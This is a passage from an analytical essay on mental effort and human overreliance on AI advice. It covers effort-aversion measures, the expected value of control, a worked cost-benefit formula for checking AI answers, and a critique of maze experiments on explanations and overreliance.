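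The other reason is that the tasks may not have included thinking that people do by choice. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that in such activities, more effort goes with less negative feeling. The meta-analysis did compare tasks that gave people more or less control, but this was control over how to do the task, and people can have a lot of it in a task they never wanted to do.

I think this second objection counts more against the claim that effort is inherently aversive than against applying the result to AI tools. A user who wants an answer and gets a question hasn't chosen to think, much like the participants in these studies. We may learn little from the meta-analysis about people who deliberately switch a chatbot to asking questions, because they have chosen to think.

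### Why people sometimes choose effort

David and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but in their original paper they address the obvious counterexample to the idea that mental effort is unpleasant: millions of people play chess. People avoid effort but also seek it out and value it, a puzzle that Inzlicht and colleagues named the effort paradox.

One explanation is that people learn to like effort because it has been rewarded before. David and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which Robert Eisenberger and his colleagues rewarded one group of five rats for running back and forth in an alley five times, and another group of five for doing so once. The first group later put more effort into pressing a lever. Effort may have become rewarding in itself, but the experiment used only ten rats, and their behaviour can't show whether they enjoyed the effort.

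Dreisbach and Jurczyk suggest that some of the paradox may come from misjudging how much effort an activity takes or how much the person doing it minds. A trained climber may need less effort than a spectator imagines, and a chess player may not mind thinking as much as other people do.

David and colleagues prefer to say that people enjoy such activities despite the effort. In their view, the appeal of chess is its benefits minus its drawbacks, which include effort. If a player is exhausted by a game but delighted to win it, the delight more than makes up for the effort.

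To test this, an experimenter would have to offer the same benefits for less effort. People who play chess despite the effort should prefer a version that takes less thought but is just as absorbing and satisfying to win, while people who value the effort itself should prefer the harder version, and some of them should accept lower pay for it. The equal-pay questions from Zerna and colleagues come close to such a test, but the levels probably weren't equally interesting, so someone who picked the 3-back over the 1-back may have been putting up with the effort to escape boredom.

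Some benefits may be impossible to separate from effort, such as the sense of ownership that Chen and Gero's participants reported. If people feel ownership only when they have done the work, it makes little practical difference whether they value the effort or what it brings. If a benefit can be separated from the effort, a direct-answer option can offer it too, and the judgment-preserving tool loses that advantage.

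### Whether the measures agree

If effort aversion were a single stable trait, people who pay a lot to avoid the 4-back should also favour the easy deck. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues, 2023) tested this in six studies with 663 people, many of them students. It compared the demand selection task, effort discounting and a set of reasoning problems, many of which have a tempting wrong answer. Psychologists have used such problems to measure effort on the theory that people who dislike thinking will settle for the tempting answer.

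The three measures were barely correlated, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Effort discounting correlated at 0.06 with choices in the demand selection task and at 0.07 with reasoning scores, and the other two measures correlated at 0.04 with each other.

Demand selection and effort discounting probably measure different things. In effort discounting, people know both the task and the pay, whereas in demand selection they have to discover which option is easier. Scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.06. Unreliable measures can hide a real relationship, and demand selection is not very reliable. When people took it again some weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the reasoning problems and 0.80 for effort discounting (although the last figure comes from only 27 people). Yet the standard correction for unreliability raises the correlation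 between the two tasks only to about 0.10.

The reasoning problems have another flaw. People with better working memory scored higher, and those who scored higher found the problems less effortful. A low score can therefore mean that someone tried hard and failed. Mækelæ and colleagues caution against using these problems to measure effort.

Need for Cognition correlated at 0.17 with effort discounting and 0.18 with reasoning, but its correlation with demand selection was not significant. The correlation with effort discounting explains about 3 percent of the variation, well below the 10 percent in the original experiment. Zerna and colleagues also cite one study in which this link disappeared after a correction for performance, and another that found no link. A designer who used Need for Cognition scores to decide which users get a more demanding AI tool would make many mistakes.

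### Choosing a measure for an AI tool

Since the measures don't agree, the right one depends on what the designer wants to know. To find out whether users prefer less thinking, the designer just has to let them choose repeatedly between two versions of the tool that differ only in how much thought they require. The versions should be clearly labeled so that users know which one takes more thought.

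Effort discounting is better for measuring how much a tool would have to offer before people accept the extra thinking. An experimenter could pay people $2 to assess a batch of loan applications with a tool that makes them answer before seeing the AI's answer, and adjust the pay for doing the same work with a tool that shows the AI's answer immediately. Both tools would have to take equally long and lead to equally good decisions, or the price would also reflect delays and mistakes. Starting with equal pay would be sensible, because some users may prefer to answer first. The price will probably also depend on the stakes, so they should resemble those in real use.

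Questionnaires are the natural way to find out how a tool feels and which step annoys people. Given the objection by Grund and colleagues, it would be wise to ask separately how difficult a step was and how intensively the person thought about it. But ratings are a weak substitute for choices. In the first experiment by Westbrook and colleagues, the prices people put on effort predicted whether they were young or old, but their combined workload ratings did not.

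None of these measures shows whether a user thought. To find out, an experimenter has to look at what the user wrote and whether it affected their decision.

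## Calculating whether thinking about AI advice is worth the effort

Someone who would pay three cents to avoid checking an AI's answer might still check it if doing so is likely to save them ten. To predict what people will do, we need to know both what they would gain from the effort and how much they dislike it. The best-known way of combining the two comes from *The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013). They proposed that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that becomes active in many demanding tasks, calculates whether a task deserves mental control, and how much. Their account of the calculation could be right even if a different part of the brain performs it.

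### The expected value of control

Control here means whatever keeps a person on a goal when distraction or habit pulls the other way. The usual example is the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as GREEN printed in red and have to name the colour of the print. Reading is automatic, so someone who exerts no control will say "green". Shenhav and colleagues describe control as a signal with an identity and an intensity. The identity is what the person sets out to do, such as naming the colour, and the intensity is how strongly they do it. The expected value of control is the expected payoff of applying a given signal, minus its cost:

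EVC(signal, state) = Σ [Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome)] − Cost(signal)

The state is the current situation, including the task's difficulty and the person's motivation. The outcomes are what could happen next, such as a right answer or an error, and Pr is the probability of each one if the person applies this signal in this state. Σ means that we add up each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The cost depends only on the signal and rises with its intensity.

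An outcome's value has two parts:

Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ × (the highest EVC available from that outcome)

The immediate reward can be negative, as when an error loses money. The other part covers the future, because an outcome is also the starting point for whatever the person does next. The factor γ, between zero and one, sets how much the future counts, so effort can be worthwhile because of what it makes possible later.

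According to the theory, people compare the possible signals and apply the one with the highest expected value until the situation changes. That signal determines both what they do and how hard they try. More control usually makes a right answer more likely but also takes more effort, so the best intensity is the point beyond which the added effort would outweigh the gain. A larger reward raises that intensity.

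For a user reading an AI's answer, the possible signals might be accepting it, checking it, or working out an answer independently. A check can range from a glance to redoing the whole problem. Accepting is the default. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes the purpose of control as getting results that habit alone would miss. A user who behaves as the theory predicts should therefore check an answer only when accepting it is likely enough to go wrong.

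### Whether effort helps and whether success pays

Effort leads to a reward only if it improves performance and better performance is rewarded. A student can study hard and learn nothing, or learn a lot and get a mark that depends on favouritism. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (Frömer, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people try less when performance doesn't determine the reward. Before each Stroop trial, a cue showed participants whether they could win 10 cents or a dollar, and whether winning would depend on a fast, correct answer or on a coin flip. The researchers weighted the coin flip so that the expected reward was the same either way and only the usefulness of trying differed.

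People gave correct answers slightly faster when the reward was higher and when it depended on their performance. In the first experiment, with 21 people, the differences were about 10 milliseconds for the higher reward and 15 for the reward that depended on performance. In the second, with 44 people, they were 5 and 6 milliseconds, and the average response took about 650 milliseconds. Accuracy didn't fall, so participants weren't just trading accuracy for speed.

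The theory also predicts that a higher reward matters more when performance determines whether people get it. The second experiment showed this, as did a third with 35 people and four levels of each factor. The effect in the first experiment was about as large as in the second but not statistically significant. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, though, pupils widened less when performance counted.

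Frömer and colleagues note that people start to disengage from a hard task at the point where trying harder stops improving their performance. Someone with no medical training who has to check a diagnosis is probably past that point. A call-centre worker whose manager counts only finished cases may be able to check an AI's answer well but gets no reward for it. Both might click through a required reasoning step. An easier question could help the person checking the diagnosis, but it wouldn't give the call-centre worker a reason to think.

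### Why thinking should cost anything

Shenhav and colleagues assume that control has a cost because people give up rewards to avoid it. Four years later, in *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort*, Shenhav, Musslick and colleagues (2017) still considered it unclear why people's capacity for control is limited and why using it feels costly. We need those answers to predict when checking an AI tool's advice will be costly. The theories are about mental effort in general, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork.

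Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, argue that people can use the same mental machinery for only a few tasks at once, so using it for one means giving up its next-best use. In their model, effort is how that loss feels, and the feeling pushes people to put less into the task. There is always some alternative, if only daydreaming. *Feeling the force* (2018), a study of brain activity during a simulated workday, describes two consequences. A harder memory task should mean giving up more, because it leaves less room for daydreaming, and the trade should get worse the longer people work for a fixed reward.

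If this is right, someone with a full inbox should give up more by checking an AI's answer than someone with little to do. Better AI could even increase what users give up by checking, because they could get three more answers in the same minute.

Other accounts attribute mental effort to limited capacity. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* (2019) separates limits on energy, such as glucose, from limits on structure, such as a bottleneck or a fixed number of processing units. It also proposes that these units weaken with long use. If so, how effortful a check feels should depend more on how heavily it loads the mind than on what else the user could be doing. Someone who has to remember a long AI answer while comparing it with a source in another window should find this effortful even when they have nothing better to do.

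Both accounts predict that people will check less towards the end of a long session, but they differ on what a bonus would do at that point. If people are only losing interest, a large enough bonus should immediately return checking to its earlier level. If their processing units have weakened, the bonus should restore only some of the checking, or people should check as often as before but less well.

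Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav (2018), in *Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance*, describe a possible reason why capacity is limited. Neural systems learn better when different tasks share the same internal representations, but tasks that share them interfere with each other when a person does them at once. The cost of control may reduce this interference by limiting how many demanding things people attempt together. The cost of a check should then depend on how much it resembles what the user is already doing. A written question about an argument should disturb someone composing that argument more than someone drawing a diagram, even if both find the question equally difficult.

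The interference and opportunity cost accounts are compatible. Musslick and colleagues suggest that interference stops people doing two demanding things at once, and that this is why they lose opportunities. Kool and Botvinick, in *The intrinsic cost of cognitive control* (2013), were less convinced by opportunity costs and preferred the simpler view that control has a cost of its own. We could try to settle this by giving users nothing else to do. If the cost lies in lost opportunities rather than in control itself, they should then stop minding the check. But they could still daydream, so the test could not completely rule out opportunity costs.

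### The sum for a single answer

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025), a paper about reasoning in language models, summarises related research in which the value of thinking is how much it is expected to improve a decision, minus the time and effort it takes. We can apply this to someone deciding whether to accept an AI's answer or check it first.

Let V be how much more a right answer is worth to the user than a wrong one, and let p be the probability that the AI is right. Accepting is then worth pV on average. A user who checks corrects a share d of the AI's errors, but also spoils a share f of its right answers by wrongly changing them. After checking, the probability of having a right answer is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d, and the user has paid an effort cost c. The gain from checking over accepting is therefore:

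V[(1 − p)d − pf] − c

The table assumes that the user corrects three quarters of the AI's errors (d = 0.75) and changes 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones (f = 0.02). These values are invented for illustration, and the gains do not account for the effort of thinking.

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 answers | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | Gain per answer if V is 50 cents | Gain per answer if V is 1 cent |
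|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 150 | 16 | 6.7 cents | 0.13 cents |
| 90% | 75 | 18 | 2.85 cents | 0.06 cents |
| 95% | 37.5 | 19 | 0.93 cents | 0.02 cents |
| 98% | 15 | 19.6 | −0.23 cents | −0.005 cents |

When the advice is 80 percent accurate and 50 cents is at stake, checking is worth a few seconds' thought. With one cent at stake, the gain is so small that almost any effort would outweigh it. When the advice is 98 percent accurate, checking makes things worse even if it takes no effort, because the user changes more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. With these values of d and f, checking becomes harmful when the advice is more than about 97.4 percent accurate.

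When an AI is accurate enough, it can be reasonable to skip the thinking a tool asks for, even for someone with no aversion to effort. A designer who sees users skipping a required check can't conclude that they dislike thinking without knowing how often the AI is right and how good the users are at checking it. If a user wrongly changes 2 percent of the AI's right answers, they need to correct only 8 percent of its errors to break even on accuracy when the AI is 80 percent accurate, but 98 percent of them when it is 98 percent accurate.

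Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how accurate the AI is on the question at hand. Suppose an AI gets 99.9 percent of routine questions right but only 80 percent of unusual ones, and one question in ten is unusual. The AI is about 98 percent accurate overall, so checking every answer would lose money, but checking only the unusual ones would gain 6.7 cents per check. If Buçinca and colleagues are right that people rely on a general impression of the AI's competence, people will often miss this gain.

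People can also choose how thoroughly to check. Suppose a glance corrects 40 percent of the AI's errors and takes effort worth one cent to the person, while a thorough check corrects 75 percent and takes effort worth five cents. Both spoil 2 percent of the right answers. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and a correct answer is worth 50 cents, glancing gains the person 2.2 cents after subtracting effort, and checking thoroughly gains 1.7. If a correct answer is worth a dollar, the thorough check gains 8.4 cents and the glance only 5.4. Someone who gives a required reasoning step very little thought may therefore be putting in about as much effort as the answer is worth to them.

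### What the sum leaves out

Real users don't know these quantities exactly, and they may misjudge the effort before they start. Researchers have tested similar calculations by having people solve mazes with AI advice. Even with exact numbers, the formula would leave out some good reasons to check the advice.

The calculation covers only one answer, so it leaves out any skill gained by checking. A student who checks an AI's algebra may get better at algebra. In the theory by Shenhav and colleagues, that benefit is part of an outcome's future value. At 98 percent accuracy and 50 cents, a check would be worth making if its later benefits were worth more than 0.23 cents plus the cost of the effort. That is a small amount, but the student has to do the work now and may give little weight to a benefit that arrives next year.

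Checking also shows people how accurate the AI is. Someone who always accepts its answers may not notice when it gets worse, or when they start asking it questions it handles badly. An occasional check can therefore be worth the effort even when it is unlikely to improve the current answer.

Responsibility is harder to include in this calculation. A doctor who signs a report is responsible for its contents, and a patient can reasonably expect the doctor to have read it, even if the doctor's corrections make reports slightly worse on average. We could assign this a value and add it to the value of checking, but many people would regard reading the report as a duty that remains even when the software improves.

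The formula also gives all errors the same weight. If an AI's mistakes are mostly missed tumours and the doctor's are mostly unnecessary follow-up scans, checking the AI's advice may be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of errors. The formula would need a separate value for each kind of error. It would also have to include the user's time, and perhaps their sense that the work is their own.

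### A cost that could fit anything

The obvious objection is that the cost term can fit any behaviour. If a user skips a check that would have gained 6.7 cents, we can say that the effort cost them more than that. If another user checks for a gain of 0.13 cents, we can say that the effort cost them less, and if someone checks at a loss, we can say that they enjoy thinking. Shenhav and colleagues' theory does not rule this out, because it requires only that the cost rise with the intensity of control.

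We can test the theory by separately measuring how much money a user would give up to avoid a check, then using that amount to predict when the user will check. Suppose the most a user would give up is three cents. In the illustration with 50 cents at stake, this user should check when the AI is 80 percent accurate, because the gain is 6.7 cents, but not when it is 90 percent accurate, because the gain is only 2.85 cents. If the user checks in both cases or in neither, either the theory or the measurement is wrong.

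In a commentary on Kurzban and colleagues, Westbrook and Braver (2013) warned that some predictions of the opportunity cost model may be untestable without methods from behavioural economics. Dreisbach and Jurczyk used one such method, effort discounting, to measure people's effort costs separately from their choices between an easy and a difficult task. They also measured how much longer the difficult task took each person. Some participants chose the difficult task more often when the reward went up, and the extra time it took them predicted how strongly they responded to the increase.

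The value people place on avoiding effort may also rise with the stakes, as it did in the memory task of Westbrook and colleagues. If the value of avoiding the effort of checking AI advice grows in proportion to V, V cancels out of the decision, and raising the stakes shouldn't make anyone more likely to check.

Musslick and colleagues tested whether the cost of mental effort can be calculated from how well people perform, using simulated people whose true costs they had set themselves. Someone who follows the theory adds control until the cost of adding more equals the gain. An experimenter can therefore raise the pay for a right answer in small steps, see how accuracy changes and calculate the cost from that. In simulations with 100 people at a time, this method recovered the true costs almost perfectly.

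But it did so only because the researchers knew three other things about each simulated person: how well they could do the task without control, how much they cared about money, and how much they cared about being right for its own sake. When people differed in these respects but the calculation assumed they were alike, the estimates got worse, sometimes enough to reverse which of two people appeared to have the higher cost. The method also produced correlations between people's costs on two tasks when the true costs were unrelated. This happened when people who were better practised at one task were also better practised at the other, or when people who cared more about money in one task also did in the other.

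The simulations contained no measurement error, so real data would be harder to interpret. If an AI tool's usage log shows that someone rarely corrects the AI, that person may find mental effort unpleasant, but they may also lack practice or care little about the result.

A model's assumptions can also mislead researchers. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) disputes an earlier experiment's evidence for a new way people control their decisions. As its title indicates, a wrong model of how people choose can be enough to make such control seem present.

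Other methods rely less on how well people perform. In *Novel methods for measuring the cost of cognitive control*, Bustamante, Baker and colleagues use a patch-foraging task alongside a version of demand selection. In patch foraging, people collect rewards from a source that gradually runs out and decide when to move on to a fresh one. If moving on requires mental effort, the reward people lose by staying too long shows how much they will give up to avoid that effort. Musslick and colleagues also suggest estimating how aversive the effort is from how far two tasks share representations. If that worked, we could predict how aversive a check would be before anyone had the chance to skip it.

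## Testing the calculation in experiments with AI advice

If people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking, they should catch more of its mistakes when checking gets easier or the reward gets bigger. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this with five studies in which 731 online workers solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI.

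Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted to know why, in most earlier experiments, explanations from the AI had made no difference to overreliance or had increased it. They suspected that the explanations saved people hardly any work. For example, Buçinca and colleagues had used photos of meals, with explanations that listed the ingredients. Guessing the calories in each ingredient and adding them up takes about as much thought as guessing the total, so people had little reason to bother with the explanation.

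### How the maze task works

Each maze had a starting point and four possible exits, and participants had to work out which exit was the real one. The AI suggested an exit, which they could accept or reject. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The researchers first tried the mazes on six workers without AI help. They kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one person got it wrong.

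The AI was right 80 percent of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5 percent of the time, so there was no general reason to defer to the AI or to ignore it. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted, which would be 25 percent if they guessed at random. Participants practised with feedback and then did the test mazes without it. The researchers gave the AI no name and didn't say how accurate it was, to keep trust from affecting the results.

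Some participants saw only the suggested exit, so they had to solve the maze to check it. Others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted line along the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the line crossed a wall, so people only had to spot the crossing.

The paper's tables report model coefficients without stating their scale. Some of the intervals extend past 150, so the coefficients can't be percentage points. They are probably log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. On that scale, an estimate of 1.74 could mean a drop in overreliance from 50 percent to about 15 percent. In the table below, a positive estimate means that the first group accepted more wrong suggestions than the second.

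| First group | Second group | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes, no explanation | Easy mazes, no explanation | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Easy mazes, no explanation | Easy mazes, highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium mazes, no explanation | Medium mazes, highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard mazes, no explanation | Hard mazes, highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
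| Medium mazes, written directions | Medium mazes, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard mazes, written directions | Hard mazes, highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard mazes, 1 cent if correct | Hard mazes, 50 cents if correct | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

### Harder mazes

The first study had 340 participants. Half did easy and medium mazes, the other half did hard ones, and half of each group saw the highlighted path. Those who didn't see it accepted far more of the AI's wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the extra effort of checking, but even people who try equally hard will get lost more often in a bigger maze, and may then sensibly accept the AI's suggestion.

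The highlighted path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, as the researchers had predicted. An unplanned analysis found that it also made people more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting whatever the AI suggested. The prediction failed for medium mazes, where the estimate was in the predicted direction but the interval included zero. The researchers suggested that these mazes hadn't been hard enough. In an earlier workshop version of the study, *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) wrote in a figure caption that explanations had helped with medium mazes too, but their estimates were the same as in the later version and didn't support that claim.

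The researchers predicted no difference for easy mazes and counted the prediction as confirmed. But the interval runs from −1.68 to 2.17, wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in hard mazes. People may also have accepted so few wrong suggestions in easy mazes that an explanation could hardly reduce the number. If they accepted 50 percent of wrong suggestions in medium mazes, the first row of the table implies that they accepted about 2 percent in easy ones.

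The theory's main claim is that explanations help more as the task gets harder. The researchers didn't test this directly, because they analysed the hard mazes in a separate model instead of comparing the effect of the highlighted path across maze sizes. The three estimated effects rise with maze size (0.16, 0.92 and 1.74), but their intervals overlap so much that the rise could be due to chance.

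A prediction about Need for Cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, also failed. People who enjoy thinking should check the AI's answer with or without an explanation, so the highlighted path should matter less to them. The researchers found no clear sign of this in hard mazes (an estimate of 0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49). They suggested that hard mazes are too difficult even for people who like to think, and reported that the expected pattern did appear in medium mazes. They may be right, but they hadn't planned to look for the pattern in medium mazes. The failure doesn't count heavily against the theory, because the trait is only weakly related to what people will pay to avoid effort.

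### Easier and harder explanations

Next, the researchers gave 170 more people the AI's path in words ("left, up, right, up"). To check it, people had to trace the directions through the maze. In both medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than the people in the first study who had seen the highlighted path. The written directions seemed to be no better than no explanation.

This supports the idea that an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. The comparison isn't fully randomised, though, because everyone who saw written directions joined later.

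A third study made the AI's mistakes very obvious. Sixteen people saw a highlighted path that stopped when it hit a wall, and 15 saw one that turned blue beyond the wall. The researchers compared both groups with the earlier participants who had done hard mazes. People who saw the path that stopped accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation (estimate 3.34, with an interval from 1.31 to 5.36), but not clearly fewer than people who saw the ordinary highlighted path (1.48, from −0.49 to 3.60). Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion. The estimate for the blue line against no explanation was 41.7, with an interval from 5.1 to 153.8, so we can conclude only that the drop in accepted wrong suggestions was large.

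Vasconcelos and colleagues took this as an early sign that people won't accept an answer they know is wrong. But people in the hard condition saw only about three wrong suggestions each. Even if 18 percent of people would accept at least one such mistake, a group of 15 would include no one who did about one time in 20. The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong, so the line itself signaled an error. A developer who could detect errors that reliably would correct the answers instead of marking them.

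### Paying for right answers

In the fourth study, 114 people earned 1 cent for each hard maze they got right in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other half, in random order. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the reward was 50 cents. If they accepted 50 percent of wrong suggestions at 1 cent, the estimate implies they would accept about 28 percent at 50 cents.

This is the paper's best evidence that accepting wrong advice is partly a choice. The same people used the same tool on mazes of the same size, so they could presumably have caught as many errors for a cent as they did for 50 cents. The result also counts against the idea that the effort of checking grows in proportion to the stakes, because then the larger bonus should have made no difference.

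This result doesn't show that people were avoiding thought in particular. Participants received $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. One extra maze with wrong advice should have brought the total to 16 mazes, with wrong advice on four. Someone who caught every error instead of accepting it would therefore have earned an average of 12.5 cents more per maze at the high rate and a quarter of a cent more at the low rate. At 20 cents a minute, that pays for about 37 seconds of checking per maze at the high rate and less than one second at the low rate. Someone who didn't mind thinking at all, but wanted a normal wage for their time, would still have skipped checking when catching an error earned only a cent.

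Vasconcelos and colleagues offered every participant both bonus rates because people judge gains against a reference point. This design may also have exaggerated the effect of pay, since a cent looks worse to someone who has just been earning 50. Half of the participants also saw the highlighted path, and they again accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those without an explanation (2.47, with an interval from 1.72 to 3.36). So making the check easier seems to have had a larger effect than multiplying the bonus by fifty.

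### What people would pay for an explanation

The last study adapted effort discounting to measure how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between doing a maze the harder way for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits, starting at 50. After five choices, the difference between 100 and the final offer was the explanation's value to that participant.

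One group of 38 valued the highlighted path 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5.2 to 28.7). Another group of 38 valued the highlighted path 18.6 credits more than written directions in medium mazes (interval 9.5 to 27.8). A hundred credits were worth 10 cents in medium mazes, so the second difference was about 1.9 cents.

These numbers are hard to trust because the printed formula for changing the offer doesn't match the text. According to the text, the offer for the easier option should fall each time someone chooses it, but the formula sets the new offer halfway between the last two. Someone who always took the explanation would see offers of 50, 25, 37.5, 31.25 and 34.375 credits and finish at about 33. The offer would rise from 25 to 37.5 just after the person accepted 25. With ordinary halving, the offer would have finished below 2.

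If the experiment used this rule, it couldn't record a value above about 67 credits, even for someone who would have given up nearly all their pay. Someone who would accept any offer of at least 30 credits values the explanation at 70, but the rule would record about 52. People would mostly stay in the right order, so the direction of the two results might still be right, but their size wouldn't mean much. The formula could equally be a misprint. The appendix doesn't repeat it, so only the code that ran the experiment would show which rule was used.

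It is also unclear whether the harder option was doing the maze alone or having the AI's suggestion without an explanation, because the paper describes it both ways. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI wrote in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that participants chose between solving mazes on their own and accepting less pay for the AI's help. If so, they gave up pay for the answer as well as the explanation. The suggestion without an explanation seems more likely, because the paper's figure caption describes the choice that way and participants practised with it beforehand.

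In either case, people may have given up credits for some reason other than saving effort. They earned credits for correct answers, and an explanation makes a correct answer more likely. If an explanation raised someone's chance of being right from 80 to 100 percent, they would average 80 credits whether a correct answer earned 100 credits without the explanation or 80 with it. They could therefore give up 20 credits for the explanation even if they didn't care about effort.

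This study showed that people most valued the kind of explanations that had reduced overreliance among other people. Vasconcelos and colleagues say it shows people making a strategic decision to overrely, but it didn't measure overreliance.

Chan, an economist at Harvard, has registered a trial, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), that could separate some of these motives. Chan plans to have 1,000 people predict whether a loan applicant repaid, with the help of an AI's prediction, and bid for a one-line explanation of that prediction. Some will see the explanation before they decide and others only afterwards, when it can't help them. Any money the second group bids must reflect curiosity or something similar. The registration lists no results.

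### Effort, time and ability

Vasconcelos and colleagues count both time and mental effort as burdens, and their experiments changed both at once. A highlighted path takes less thought to check than a list of directions, but it is also much quicker to check. This isn't a problem for their theory, which says only that people respond to such burdens. But it makes the experiments weaker evidence that people reject AI tools because they dislike thinking, since participants may have wanted to save time.

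The explanations also changed how well people could check. In the formula for a single answer, a highlighted path might lower the effort cost c, or it might raise d, the share of the AI's errors that a user who checks will correct. Someone tracing 80 written steps through a maze can lose their place and miss the error despite trying hard. Both changes make checking more worthwhile, but only the first makes it less effortful. Knowing who had tried to check would help separate the two. The researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had solved the maze first, verified the AI's suggestion or always accepted it, but none of the paper's models uses the answers.

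One experiment removed most of the time people could save by relying on the AI. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance Using EEG*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people to identify objects such as boats and dogs in noisy images, some of them barely recognisable. Participants had six seconds to answer alone, then six more to decide again with the AI's answer on the screen. The researchers estimated mental workload from the brain's electrical activity. Participants relied on the AI sensibly when their workload was low, but were prone to rely on it too much when their workload was high.

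Everyone had the same six seconds, so people probably didn't accept the AI's answers to save time. It's also unclear whether they did it to save effort. The pictures were hard because more than one answer was plausible, so people may have accepted the AI's answer because they had no better one.

Explanations made no significant difference in that experiment, even for the hardest pictures. They were heatmaps showing which parts of the image had most influenced the AI. A heatmap can highlight the right part of a picture without showing whether the object is a dog or a cat, so it doesn't make checking the AI's answer much easier. The maze theory therefore wouldn't predict a large benefit. With only 34 people, the experiment could also have missed a small one.

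### Tests on more realistic tasks

Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried a more realistic task. In two studies described in their appendix, people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The effects didn't appear to be large, so the researchers stopped well short of the planned number of participants and didn't report the figures.

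The researchers concluded that five paragraphs weren't much harder than one, because people could skim for the relevant words. Among participants given the longer text and no explanation, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other said they had done something like that. The researchers also revised their theory. They had expected explanations to add work in easy tasks, and now expected only that explanations wouldn't reduce it. Both changes are reasonable, and they registered the main maze predictions in advance. But the theory's best evidence comes from a task they chose after a more ordinary one had shown little.

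Other results fit the theory less well. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance, both when people looked for the shortest route through a network and when they corrected spelling and grammar. Under the theory, a partial explanation should make checking less attractive, because it leaves the user more to work out than a full one.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people can tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice. The interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Only two experiments used people with relevant expertise. Reviews like this can't show whether the successful interventions were the ones that made checking the advice easier, because researchers rarely measure how much work it takes.

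Nobody appears to have repeated the maze studies with a language model. A chatbot usually explains its answers in prose, which the reader has to follow step by step, much like the written directions that didn't help people in the mazes. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few kinds of explanation that take substantially less work to check than doing the task by hand. These may already exist for some work. A programmer can run a test on an AI's code and see it fail without reading every line, but a student has no similar way to check an AI's essay on the causes of a war.

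### Accepting wrong advice is not leaving a tool

Participants in the maze studies never had to think, because they could always accept the AI's suggestion with a click. The researchers counted how often they accepted suggestions that were wrong. The studies therefore couldn't show whether people would dislike, evade or leave a tool that made it harder to accept suggestions without thinking. People who accepted every suggestion were still using the tool, and they had no other AI to switch to. The last study did let people choose between two ways of working, but they gave up pay for the one that made the work easier.

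Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance by making it harder to go along with the AI. Participants in an experiment can respond only by thinking more or by getting through the step some other way, but people outside the experiment can also open another chatbot. The theory therefore predicts both that people will check the AI better while using the tool and that more of them will leave it. Which effect is larger will depend on how easy it is to leave.

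People may also find a substitute for checking that takes less effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who had no time for explanations of the AI's prediction for each patient and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. The clinicians wanted to settle once whether the AI was reliable instead of investigating it at every appointment, which a designer could easily mistake for laziness.

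Even within the experiment, small design changes affected how people weighed effort. In pilot tests, the results changed when the researchers added a progress bar, told people how many questions there were or gave the AI a name. Participants also knew roughly how much work a check would take, because they had practised on mazes of the same size, with and without the AI, and seen which of their answers were right. Most users lack this practice, so someone who opens a new AI tool and is asked to type their reasons has to guess how much work that will take.

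## Checking whether users estimate the effort correctly

People who overestimate the effort of checking an AI's answer may skip the check even when it is worthwhile. Suppose someone would gain five cents by checking, and the effort would bother them as much as losing three cents. If they expect it to bother them as much as losing eight, they will skip the check and never find out that they were wrong. People can misjudge the benefits just as easily. Someone who overestimates how much time a direct-answer option saves may choose it even when thinking the problem through would be quicker.

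In a usage log, someone who overestimates the effort looks the same as someone who judges it correctly and dislikes it. But showing people how little effort a step takes will help only those who overestimated it.

### What people expect AI to save

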